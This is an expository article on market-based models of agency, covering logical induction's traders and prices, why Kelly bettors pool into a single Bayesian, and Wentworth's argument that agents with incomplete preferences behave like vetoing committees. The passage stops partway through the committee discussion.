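# Markets of traders and subagents as models of agency after logical induction

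## What is a market of traders, and what did logical induction use it for?

A market model of agency treats an agent as a group of smaller parts that trade, bet or bargain with each other, and explains the agent's beliefs and actions by those interactions. Economists and statisticians have long modelled groups of people this way. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the same tools to a single reasoner, modelling its beliefs as prices in a market of competing computer programs. Since then, Scott Garrabrant and others, chiefly Abram Demski, John Wentworth and Richard Ngo, have used markets, bettors and committees to model whole agents, with preferences and actions as well as beliefs. Their work bears on decision theory's old assumption that a rational agent maximizes the expected value of a single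 utility function, because an agent whose parts want different things may not do so.

### The standard model of an agent

The usual agent in decision theory has probabilities, which measure how likely it thinks each outcome is, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The agent scores an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. An even chance of utility 10 or 0 scores 5, so the agent chooses it over a sure outcome with utility 4. An agent that ranks every option by this score is an expected utility maximizer.

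Why should a rational agent look like that? The classic answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and it rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or counts the two as equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
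- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into A and B, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when some utility function's expected value ranks the options as the agent does. That function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. The theorem only requires the agent to choose as if it calculated expected utility, whether or not it actually does.

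A money pump is the standard argument for accepting such axioms. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, each time strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. It starts with a cherry. A merchant offers the banana for the cherry and $1, then the apple for the banana and $1, then the cherry for the apple and $1. The agent accepts every offer and ends with the cherry it began with, $3 poorer. The merchant can then repeat the cycle. An agent with transitive preferences can't be exploited this way. The argument is simplest for transitivity. For independence and completeness, it needs extra assumptions about how the agent handles a sequence of offers, and much of the later dispute about subagents is over those assumptions.

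A Dutch book exploits inconsistent beliefs, much as a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. Suppose a reasoner considers 40 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and also for one that pays $1 if it lands tails. A bookmaker can buy both tickets from the reasoner for 80 cents and collect $1 however the coin lands. If the two prices add up to more than $1, the bookmaker sells the reasoner both tickets instead. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such arguments around 1930 to defend the view that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

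The defence requires too much of anyone who reasons about mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, and the laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. So a perfectly coherent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything. The argument about the bookmaker has the same flaw. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book against you merely by knowing a logical fact that you don't. Only a logically omniscient reasoner, one that has already drawn every consequence of what it knows, would be safe.

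### Shares, traders and exploitation

*Logical Induction* addresses this by weakening the bookmaker. A reasoner may lose some money, and it counts as irrational only if a bookmaker with limited computing power can make unlimited money from it while risking a limited amount.

Logical induction treats each sentence of a formal language as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), an abridged account of the theory, describes such a price as both a degree of belief and a stance on which bets are desirable. The market is the whole sequence of daily price lists.

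A deductive process runs alongside the market and slowly but reliably produces theorems. The usual example is a program that by day n has listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed so far true. Many plausible worlds contain arithmetical absurdities that the listed theorems don't yet rule out. The definition deliberately allows such worlds, because a limited reasoner could not rule them all out.

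A trader is a strategy that takes the history of prices, including today's, and returns orders to buy and sell. If a share of one sentence costs 40 cents and a share of another costs 30 cents, buying three of the first and selling two of the second costs a net 60 cents. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. The polynomial limit is chosen for convenience, and the theory still works with a stricter one, which gives a less capable reasoner that runs faster.

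The definition doesn't require a trader to have a view of the world. One example trader in *Logical Induction* compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. It profits from any gap between the two prices without any information about what the sentence means. Older schemes for combining experts, such as Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, weigh complete predictors against each other, whereas an expert in logical induction can consist of a single small correction to the prices.

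A trader's purchases and sales up to day n have a net value in each plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all worlds plausible at the time, are bounded below but not above. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. It would risk only a finite sum before the proof appeared, and would gain 50 cents a day from then on.

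Valuing shares by plausible worlds matters because some profitable bets never pay out. Suppose a trader spends $5 on ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten shares of B at 30 cents each, where "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 together in every plausible world, although no proof will ever settle which of the two sentences is true. "Pays $1 if proved" is therefore a useful first approximation of what a share is, but too narrow a definition.

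A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion. The criterion constrains only the prices, so the reasoner does not have to produce them by simulating traders.

### How to build prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can find such prices, using an algorithm with four steps.

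The algorithm begins by listing the traders. There is no general way to tell which programs run in polynomial time, so it goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows, and uses any valid trading strategy the program has produced by then. If there is none, that entry makes no trade that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on the list.

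The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. If a copy's past trades have already lost its whole budget in some plausible world, it may not trade again. Otherwise the algorithm shrinks today's order as much as needed to keep the copy from overspending in any plausible world. For example, if a copy with a $5 budget is $3 down in the worst world, it has $2 left there. If today's order could lose $4 in that world, the algorithm cuts the order in half. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses by definition, so some whole-dollar budget is large enough never to restrict its trades.

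The paper then combines the copies into a single trader called the trading firm. The copy of trader number k with budget b has weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ, and trader k joins only on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite. No copy can lose more than its budget, so the most the firm can lose is the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is $2. If any trader on the list can make unlimited money, the firm receives a fixed fraction of that money and loses at most $2 on everything else, so the firm exploits the market too. Therefore, if the firm can't exploit the market, no trader on the list can.

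The remaining step is to find prices at which the firm cannot gain. Given any list of prices for the sentences the firm might trade today, a rule produces new prices by adding to each price the amount of that sentence the firm would order at the listed prices. The price rises where the firm buys and falls where it sells, but stays between $0 and $1. If the firm's orders change continuously with prices, so do the new prices, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

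At that fixed point, any sentence the firm still wants to buy must already be priced at $1, because otherwise the rule would raise its price. A share is never worth more than $1, so the firm cannot profit from buying it. By the same reasoning, any sentence the firm still wants to sell must be priced at $0. The firm does not trade any other sentences.

An exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The firm's total gains therefore stay below $1. Because its gains are bounded, the firm does not exploit the prices, so none of the listed traders does either.

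Continuity matters because without it, there may be no price at which a trader stops trading. For example, suppose a sentence is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying below 50 cents to selling at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. A continuous trader's order must pass through zero between buying and selling, so there is some price at which it doesn't trade. On a sequence of such sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices converge to 50 cents.

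Proofs affect the algorithm only through the traders' budgets, by determining which worlds remain plausible and so which traders have money left. The price-setting step uses no mathematics about the sentences and would run the same way on meaningless symbols, so the reasoner learns from its theorem list only through traders gaining or losing money.

### A trader that sells sevens

A toy case shows how this produces a sensible probability. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the sentence "the digit of π at position Ack(n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that its fourth or fifth value is too large to write out. The nth digit would be too easy, because a polynomial-time program can find it by day n, so a good trader could compute the answer. In this example, we assume that no efficient method predicts the digits at the Ackermann positions and that one in ten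 of them is a 7.

Suppose the reasoner prices each day's sentence at 15 cents. A trader that sells one share collects 15 cents and owes $1 if the digit is a 7. Over a hundred settled sales, it collects $15 and pays out about $10, a gain of about 5 cents a share.

"Sell whenever the price exceeds 10 cents" is not a legal strategy, because the order jumps from nothing to a full share at a single price. The trader in the proof leaves a margin above 10 cents and increases its order gradually. For example, it might sell nothing up to 12 cents, half a share at 13 cents and a full share from 14 cents upwards. It also has to limit its exposure, because these digits take an enormous time to compute, and until then there are plausible worlds in which every one of them is a 7. With a thousand unsettled sales at 15 cents, the trader would be down $850 in the worst of those worlds, and its losses there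 would grow without limit as it kept selling. The trader therefore never has more than one share's worth of sales open, and waits for a result before it sells again.

With both repairs, the argument works. If the price rose above 14 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would keep selling forever. One in ten of those sales would cost it $1, provided that the digits are unpredictable, meaning that no efficient rule for choosing days, even one that uses the prices, picks out days on which sevens are more common. An early run of sevens could put the trader behind by a finite amount, but its profit would then grow without limit. Since no trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price must eventually stay below 14 cents. The same argument works for any threshold above 10 cents, and a similar argument, with a trader that buys when the price is too low, shows that the price must eventually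 stay above any threshold below 10 cents, so the price converges to 10 cents.

Suppose the seller trades with an enthusiast, a trader that buys half a share at any price near these, and the two have equal weight. The price that day is 13 cents, because the seller offers half a share at that price and the two orders cancel. The enthusiast overpays by 3 cents a share on average. Once its losses pass $1, its smallest-budget copy drops out and its weight falls to about half. It then buys only a quarter of a share, so the price falls to 12.5 cents. After the enthusiast loses another dollar, the price falls again, to 12.25 cents. Sellers with narrower margins push it lower still.

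### What the criterion implies

The same proof pattern applies to other flaws in the prices that a polynomial-time program could detect. If we can describe a trader that profits from the flaw, then a logical inductor cannot go on having it. Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that earlier writers wanted a good reasoner about mathematics to have. They designed the algorithm for only two of them, computability and resistance to efficient Dutch books, and derived ten more from the criterion.

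One of the ten is coherence in the limit. The price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices form a probability distribution: theorems cost $1, contradictions cost $0, and the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B when they exclude each other.

A logical inductor learns patterns faster than the deductive process proves their instances. This is a stronger result than coherence in the limit, since a reasoner could eventually get theorems right by waiting for proofs. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. For each input n, the claim "the output is 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, perhaps for centuries. The claims only need to be easy to write down for the price of the nth claim on day n to approach $1, however long its proof is. Garrabrant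 and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" also come to add up to $1, long before anybody can tell which of the three is right.

A logical inductor also trusts its later beliefs. The probability it gives a sentence today approaches its current estimate of the probability it will give that sentence on a chosen later date. Roughly, if it supposes that its probability for a sentence will be above 95% on that later date, its probability under that supposition is at least 95%, even if its present probability is low. The exact theorem phases this condition in gradually, as the traders do with their orders, to avoid problems with sentences that refer to their own future prices.

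These guarantees all concern the long run, and no computable function bounds the time by which a theorem's price must come close to $1. If all the prices on day 23 were replaced with zeros, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a finite amount from a finite number of bad days. "Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is valuable as a standard of good reasoning for a mind that cannot think of everything, and as proof that a computable mind can meet that standard.

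### Beliefs without preferences

A logical inductor is an incomplete model of an agent, though. It may price a seven at 10 cents, but the price measures how likely the sentence is, and no outcome is better or worse for the system than any other. It also doesn't act. It only publishes prices, and the imagined person behind the counter has to trade with whoever comes. It doesn't even choose which sentences to spend its computing time on. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among the properties their algorithm lacks.

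A designer could build an agent around a logical inductor. The inductor gives well-behaved expected values for uncertain quantities, so the designer could define a utility for each outcome, use the inductor to estimate the expected utility of each option, and have a separate routine pick the highest. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a similar role when they propose logical inductors as replacements for the all-knowing reasoners in models from game theory and economics. This would repair the probabilities in the standard model but leave the rest unchanged, including the single utility function that the designer wrote. The traders would have no part in that function, and the money they gain and lose only measures how well they correct the prices. To model a whole agent, a market needs traders with goals of their own, or prices that determine what the system does.

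## Why does a pool of Kelly bettors act like one Bayesian?

Suppose every trader in a market has a probability for each outcome and bets by the Kelly rule, which makes wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. The market price then equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. After each outcome, each trader's share of the money is multiplied by the probability that trader gave to what happened, and the shares are rescaled to add up to one. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of rival hypotheses in the same way, so the pool as a whole bets like one Bayesian, even if no individual trader learns anything. A trader's share of the wealth is therefore an exact measure of trust in that trader, whereas wealth in a logical inductor has no such exact meaning.

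### How much to bet

The rule comes from John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, whose *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) imagines a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a noisy wire while he can still bet on them. The teams are evenly matched, so he can bet at even money, and each message is right with probability q. Betting everything on every game maximizes his expected wealth, which grows by a factor of 2q per bet. But he goes broke the first time a message is wrong, which happens with probability one if he plays forever.

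Suppose he stakes a fixed fraction f of his money each time. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets he wins a share q of the time, so the average growth in the logarithm of his wealth approaches

q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f).

This is largest when f = 2q − 1. If the messages are right 60% of the time, he should stake 20% of his money. After 60 wins and 40 losses, he will have turned $100 into about $749. Staking 40% would have left him with about $78 from the same results.

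Kelly showed that, with probability one, his gambler eventually overtakes a rival who always stakes some other fraction, and then stays ahead. He left open whether the gambler also beats rivals who vary their stakes, and Leo Breiman and other mathematicians later extended the result. The argument depends on reinvestment. Kelly wrote that if the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

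A second result in the same paper makes the rule easier to use. Suppose a heads ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, a tails ticket pays $1 if it lands tails, and the two prices add up to $1, so the bookmaker takes no cut. One ticket of each kind is as good as a dollar in cash, so the gambler loses nothing by spending all his money on tickets. If he gives heads a probability of p and spends a fraction a of his money on heads tickets, the expected logarithm of his wealth is

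p log a + (1 − p) log(1 − a),

plus a term that depends only on the prices. The maximum is at a = p. He should divide his money between the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds are.

### From bets to Bayes' rule

In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock worked out what happens when Kelly bettors trade with each other. Let trader i own a share wᵢ of all the money and give heads probability pᵢ, and let m be the price of a heads ticket. The trader spends wᵢpᵢ on heads tickets and gets wᵢpᵢ/m of them. If the coin lands heads, each heads ticket pays $1 and the tails tickets are worthless, so the trader ends up with wᵢpᵢ/m.

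Nobody outside the market adds or removes money, so the traders' shares must still add up to 1. That is only possible if m is the sum of wᵢpᵢ over all the traders, which is the wealth-weighted average of their probabilities. The trader's new share is therefore

wᵢpᵢ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …).

This is Bayes' rule, with the old shares as the prior probabilities and pᵢ as the probability of heads under hypothesis i. If the coin lands tails, the same holds with 1 − pᵢ in place of pᵢ.

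Economists had already found most of this. A Kelly bettor makes the same choices as an investor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, and Mark Rubinstein derived the price formula for such investors in the 1970s. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley also derive how wealth moves and conclude that "the market is a Bayesian learner".

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth, each with a fixed, randomly chosen belief about how often an event happens. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, traders with beliefs near two thirds held most of the money. The distribution of wealth almost exactly matched the beliefs of a Bayesian who had started out considering every frequency equally likely and seen the same 15 results. Because the traders' beliefs were fixed, all the learning came from money moving between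 them.

The equivalence also limits how much worse the market can predict than its best trader, for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks. After any number of rounds, a trader's share of the wealth equals its initial share times the probability it gave to the whole run of outcomes, divided by the probability the market gave to that run. No share can exceed 1, so if 100 traders start with equal wealth, the market must have given the actual run at least a hundredth of the probability that the best trader gave it. A forecaster who gives probability p to an outcome that then happens has a logarithmic loss of ln(1/p). By this measure, the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, regardless of the number of rounds.

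But in the long run, a market like this can only be as accurate as its most accurate trader. Suppose a fair coin is flipped forever in a market with two traders, one who puts the chance of heads at 60% and one who puts it at 10%. The first trader is closer to the truth and ends up with nearly all the money, so the price of a heads ticket converges to 60 cents. Blume and Easley point out that if no trader has correct beliefs, the market settles on the beliefs closest to the truth, and its prices stay wrong.

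The exact match with Bayes' rule depends on the traders using the Kelly rule. If they instead have constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that the dollar amount they are willing to risk doesn't depend on their wealth, Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the price becomes a weighted geometric average of their beliefs. The looser claim that markets move money towards people with accurate beliefs, which economists call the market selection hypothesis, holds more widely. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible outcome, who survives depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

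When markets are incomplete, the hypothesis can fail. For example, over-optimistic traders may push an asset's price so high that better-informed traders sensibly spend their money now instead of investing it, and so save too little to survive. Someone who models a mind as a market can avoid this problem by assuming that the parts can bet on everything and never spend their winnings, but these are extra assumptions about the mind.

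### Three bettors and a coin

In Garrabrant's example, an outside bookmaker accepts bets of any size on either side of a coin flip at even odds. There are three bettors, here called Scott, Kay and Marge. Scott has $100 and thinks tails has a 40% chance. Kay has $100 and thinks tails has a 90% chance. Marge has $200 and knows nothing about coins, but she knows what the other two believe and thinks they are equally likely to be right. So she averages their probabilities and gives tails a 65% chance.

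Each bettor divides their money in proportion to their probabilities. Scott puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, which is the same as a single bet of $20 on heads. Kay puts $90 on tails and $10 on heads, for a net $80 on tails. Marge puts $130 on tails and $70 on heads, for a net $60 on tails.

The coin lands heads. Scott now has $120, Kay has $20 and Marge has $140. Scott and Kay keep their old beliefs, but Marge updates hers. Scott gave heads six times the probability that Kay did, so by Bayes' rule Marge now considers him six times as likely as Kay to be right. Her new probability for heads is 6/7 × 60% + 1/7 × 10%, which is 37/70, or about 53%. On the second flip she puts $74 on heads and $66 on tails, a net bet of $8 on heads.

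| Bettor | Money at first | Chance of heads | First bet | Money after heads | New chance of heads | Second bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott | $100 | 60% | $20 on heads | $120 | 60% | $24 on heads |
| Kay | $100 | 10% | $80 on tails | $20 | 10% | $16 on tails |
| Scott and Kay together | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 | 37/70 | $8 on heads |
| Marge | $200 | 35% | $60 on tails | $140 | 37/70 | $8 on heads |

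The last two rows are identical, so if you see only the money going into and out of Scott and Kay's combined account, you can't tell the pair from Marge. This is because a Kelly bettor's wealth after heads is proportional to their starting money times their probability for heads. The sum of these products for Scott and Kay equals their total money times their weighted average probability. The same is true for groups of any size, including groups made of smaller groups.

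We can also split what happens inside the box into two bets. Scott and Kay together bet $60 on tails against the bookmaker and lose, which reduces their total from $200 to $140. They also bet against each other at their average price of 35 cents for a heads ticket, and this internal bet is the Bayesian update, which raises Scott's share of the total from one half to six sevenths. Garrabrant suggests that we can also understand a single Bayesian as a collection of bettors whose currency is the reasoner's trust in each of them.

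Bettors who put all their money on the likeliest outcome lack this property. At even odds, this policy maximizes expected winnings, but Marge would bet $200 on tails, while Scott's $100 on heads and Kay's $100 on tails would cancel out. The net bet would therefore depend on whether the same beliefs and money belonged to one person or two.

Such a policy works like a majority vote, so the result depends on how the bettors are grouped into voting blocs. Take two bettors like Scott and one like Kay, each with $100. If they bet separately, they put a net $100 on heads. If they merge, their average probability for heads is about 43%, so they put all $300 on tails. Kelly bettors with the same beliefs put a net $40 on tails whether or not they merge. Garrabrant compares the Kelly rule to proportional representation, and suspects that much of what people call politics is a fight over where to draw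 the boundaries between groups.

The exact match requires a bookmaker who charges nothing. Suppose a winning bettor wins only 95 cents for each dollar staked. Scott's Kelly bet falls to $17.89 on heads and Kay's to $79.47 on tails. Together they bet a net $61.58 on tails, while Marge bets only $56.32. Scott and Kay each pay the bookmaker's charge on bets that partly cancel out, whereas Marge combines their opposing views before she bets and avoids the charge on the part that cancels. So it matters again whether there are two bettors or one, unless Scott and Kay can settle their disagreement between themselves before they go to the bookmaker.

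So far, this is consistent with the standard model of an agent. Each bettor maximizes expected utility, with the logarithm of wealth as the utility function, and so does the pool. The bettors disagree about the coin, but they all want money. If they wanted to spend it on different things, each flip would also change how much of the pooled money went toward each bettor's goals.

### Possible selves as owners

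Garrabrant gives a reason for Kelly betting that doesn't involve long-run growth. Before Scott looks at the coin, he has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails, and his bet affects both. He thinks he is 60% likely to become the first. Garrabrant proposes that the heads-self therefore owns $60 of the $100 and the tails-self owns $40. Each can only use money in the world where he exists, so each bets his whole share on that world. The two bets net out to Scott's $20 on heads.

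A bettor who maximizes expected money instead gives everything to the heads-self, because a dollar there counts 1.5 times as much as a dollar for the tails-self. On Garrabrant's view, this takes $40 that rightfully belongs to the tails-self for the sake of a larger expected total.

When the bookmaker takes a cut, the two selves waste money by betting on opposite sides. If Scott wins only 95 cents per dollar staked, bets of $60 on heads and $40 on tails leave him with $117 after heads and $78 after tails. A single bet of $17.89 on heads leaves him with the same $117 after heads, but $82.11 after tails. Garrabrant has the selves divide such savings by Nash bargaining, a rule for fair compromise, and the result is again the bet that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth.

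The long-run argument and the ownership argument lead to the same stakes in most of the cases gamblers care about, but they rest on different premises. Kelly's argument applies to anyone who wants to end up richer, provided there are many bets and winnings are reinvested. Garrabrant's applies even to a single bet, but it persuades only someone who already accepts that a possible self has a claim on present resources in proportion to its probability. An agent that cares only about its expected total can reject that premise. The two arguments lead to different stakes for the gambler with the weekly dollar. Kelly would have him stake all of it on the best bet, but if he divides each week's dollar among the selves who might exist at the end of that week, he should split it between the outcomes.

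### Betting less than Kelly recommends

Many professional gamblers stake only part of what the Kelly rule recommends, such as half. They usually say that full Kelly bets are too volatile, or that they don't fully trust their own probabilities. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the practice has a precise meaning. At a market price of m, a Kelly bettor who gives heads a probability p above m risks a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth. Staking λ times that amount is the same as placing a full Kelly bet with the probability

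λp + (1 − λ)m.

A fractional Kelly bettor behaves like a full Kelly bettor who has moved part of the way towards the market's probability. If Scott bets half of what the rule recommends at even odds, he stakes $10 on heads, the same as a full Kelly bet with a probability of 55%. The fraction, λ, can reflect how much evidence is behind the bettor's belief and the market's price. If Scott's belief comes from 10 flips and he thinks the price reflects 30 others, λ should be 10/(10 + 30), or one quarter.

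Traders have good reason to defer to the market. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. In some economic models, perfectly rational traders would defer completely because the price already reflects everything that any of them knows, so nobody would want to trade.

Garrabrant distinguishes the half-Kelly bettor from an ordinary Bayesian with more moderate beliefs by what happens after the first bet. Suppose Scott divides his $100 equally between his own view and deference to the market. The half that follows his own view bets $10 on heads, and the deferring half bets nothing. After heads, the first half has $60 and the second still has $50. A Bayesian would now trust Scott's own view more, by 6 to 5. The half-Kelly bettor divides the $110 equally again, which moves $5 from the view that won to the one that didn't bet. Garrabrant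 considers this reasonable for people who don't fully trust their own ability to update.

Beygelzimer and colleagues propose raising λ when the bettor's own view does well and lowering it when that view does badly. Under this rule, a bettor who starts with equal trust in their own view and the market price loses at most half their wealth, however bad their view is.

Fixed fractions also change how the market price responds to past outcomes. The price is still a weighted average, but each trader's weight is now wealth multiplied by λ. In a simulation with λ = 0.2, the price never settled as it did with full Kelly bettors. It followed an average of past outcomes in which each round counted for 4% less than the one after it.

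### Why a trader is not a hypothesis

The derivation of Bayes' rule doesn't depend on where a trader's probabilities come from. A trader may change them between rounds for any reason, and its wealth will still change by the same formula. Demski (2020) uses this freedom in *The Bayesian Tyrant* to explain how logical induction differs from ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

In Demski's parable, a king runs his country on the forecasts of a betting market. One trader, the Fool, makes money without knowing anything about the country. First he exploits differences between the odds at the market and at a tavern. When the king closes the tavern's betting, the Fool starts recording how often the market's forecasts come true. He notices, for example, that events priced at 90 cents happen only 85% of the time, so he can sell at 90 cents and gain an average of 5 cents a share. The disgusted king decrees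 that all bets must be Kelly bets, and that traders must derive their probabilities by Bayes' rule from distributions they registered in advance.

Most of the traders leave, but the Fool stays and registers a distribution that depends only on numbers posted on a tree. The excluded gamblers post those numbers after working out the odds by their old methods. The Fool's bets fully comply with the law, and they drive the honest Bayesians out of the market.

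Demski distinguishes weighing hypotheses by Bayes' rule from requiring each hypothesis to update itself by Bayes' rule. A pool of Kelly bettors does only the first. Demski sees no reason why the members that do update by Bayes' rule should win, at least in mathematics, where a reasoner can improve its estimate of a digit of π by calculating for longer, without any new observation of the kind that Bayes' rule takes as input. He offers this as a reason for doubt and does not prove that those members would lose.

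Unlike Kelly bettors, the traders in a logical inductor need not have probabilities. The double-negation trader, for example, has no pᵢ. The market price is therefore the point at which the traders' orders balance, rather than an average of their beliefs. This lets a logical inductor do better than the Kelly market that settled on 60 cents for a fair coin. If half of an endless series of unpredictable sentences are true, a trader like the seller of sevens would profit by selling at 60 cents until the price fell.

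Ngo (2026) argues in *Towards a Formal Scientific Epistemology* that traders resemble scientific theories more than Bayesian hypotheses. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a probability to every possible observation, and at most one of the rival hypotheses can be true. A scientific theory can cover only its own subject. For example, one commenter on Ngo's post remarks that the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly tritium decays. Traders can specialize in the same way, and several of them can be right at once about different things.

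The two kinds of reasoner also treat old evidence differently. A Bayesian can score a newly invented hypothesis on all past data, whereas a trader earns money only from bets it makes after it joins the market. Ngo places science between the two. Scientists give a theory some credit for explaining known facts, but less than for successful predictions, because its inventor may have designed it to fit those facts. He doesn't know how to give traders this kind of partial credit, since a trader that had joined earlier would have changed the prices at which everyone else traded.

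Ngo likes the idea that a trader's wealth could measure how true its model of the world is, but sees a difficulty. If a trader with a mostly true theory splits its money among many traders with slightly different versions of that theory, each version is about as true as the original, but each trader has much less money. This isn't a problem in a Kelly pool, because a bettor's share of the money represents the probability that this bettor, rather than any other, is right. Wealth can't be interpreted this way when the traders can all be right at once.

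Another commenter objects that wealth matters even less in the algorithm for logical induction. A trader's weight depends on its place in the list of traders, not its earnings, and any computable list would work. Past profits only let a trader place larger orders, if its strategy includes them. Ngo would like a proof that nearly all the wealth eventually goes to traders with a particular kind of strategy, such as Kelly betting, but doesn't have one.

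## Can a system be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function?

A pool of Kelly bettors behaves like one agent because its members all want money and disagree only about facts. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) argues that a system whose parts want different things can be safe from money pumps without having a utility function, and that any such system behaves like a committee whose members each have a veto. Economists had already proved much of the mathematics. Wentworth also suggests that a mind that behaves like a committee contains real subagents, but this claim has much weaker support.

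### An agent that keeps the pizza it has

Wentworth's example is an agent that chooses among four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and one with both toppings. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to either one alone. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

A merchant can't pump money out of this agent. The agent would have to go round a cycle of swaps to end up where it started but poorer, and its preferences contain no cycle. If the agent has a mushroom pizza and the merchant asks for a penny to swap it for pepperoni, the agent refuses, so the merchant can never sell the mushroom pizza back.

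No utility function over pizzas describes this behaviour. If either pepperoni or mushroom had the higher utility, the agent would trade the other for it. If they had equal utility, the agent would swap one for the other when offered an extra penny, but it still refuses. Its preferences are incomplete, because it neither ranks the two pizzas nor considers them equally good.

An agent that can't rank some options must keep what it has unless it is offered something it prefers, or it can be exploited. Suppose an agent instead swaps freely between options it can't rank, and it can't rank a mushroom pizza against a pepperoni pizza, with or without an extra dollar. It could swap a pepperoni pizza and a dollar for a mushroom pizza, then swap the mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza, and end up a dollar poorer. An agent that swaps only for something it prefers would refuse the first swap.

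Economists had used such rules before. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes Truman Bewley's inertia condition, under which a person leaves a default option only for one they prefer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) summarizes a model by Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok in which people choose the status quo whenever they can't compare the options.

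We can still number the pizzas so that whenever the agent prefers one to another, the preferred pizza has the higher number. Wentworth calls such numbers a weak utility function. For example, plain cheese could get 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2, and both toppings 3. But we could equally well swap the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom. Either way, the numbers imply a preference between pepperoni and mushroom that the agent doesn't have.

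### A committee in which every member has a veto

Wentworth replaces the single utility function with a committee of two. One member cares only about whether the pizza has pepperoni, and the other only about whether it has mushrooms. The committee makes a swap only if at least one member gains and neither loses.

| Pizza | Utility for the pepperoni member | Utility for the mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
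| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 1 | 1 |

The committee reproduces all the agent's preferences. It accepts any topping in place of plain cheese, but one member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom and the other vetoes the reverse. Nobody can pump the committee because every swap it accepts raises the sum of its members' utilities, so no series of swaps can bring it back to where it began. If both members also like money, it can't return to the same pizza with less money.

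The veto rule doesn't settle every choice. If the committee has plain cheese and someone offers it pepperoni or mushroom, neither member will veto either trade. The choice then has to depend on something other than their preferences, perhaps the order in which they make suggestions, and the committee will keep whichever pizza it takes.

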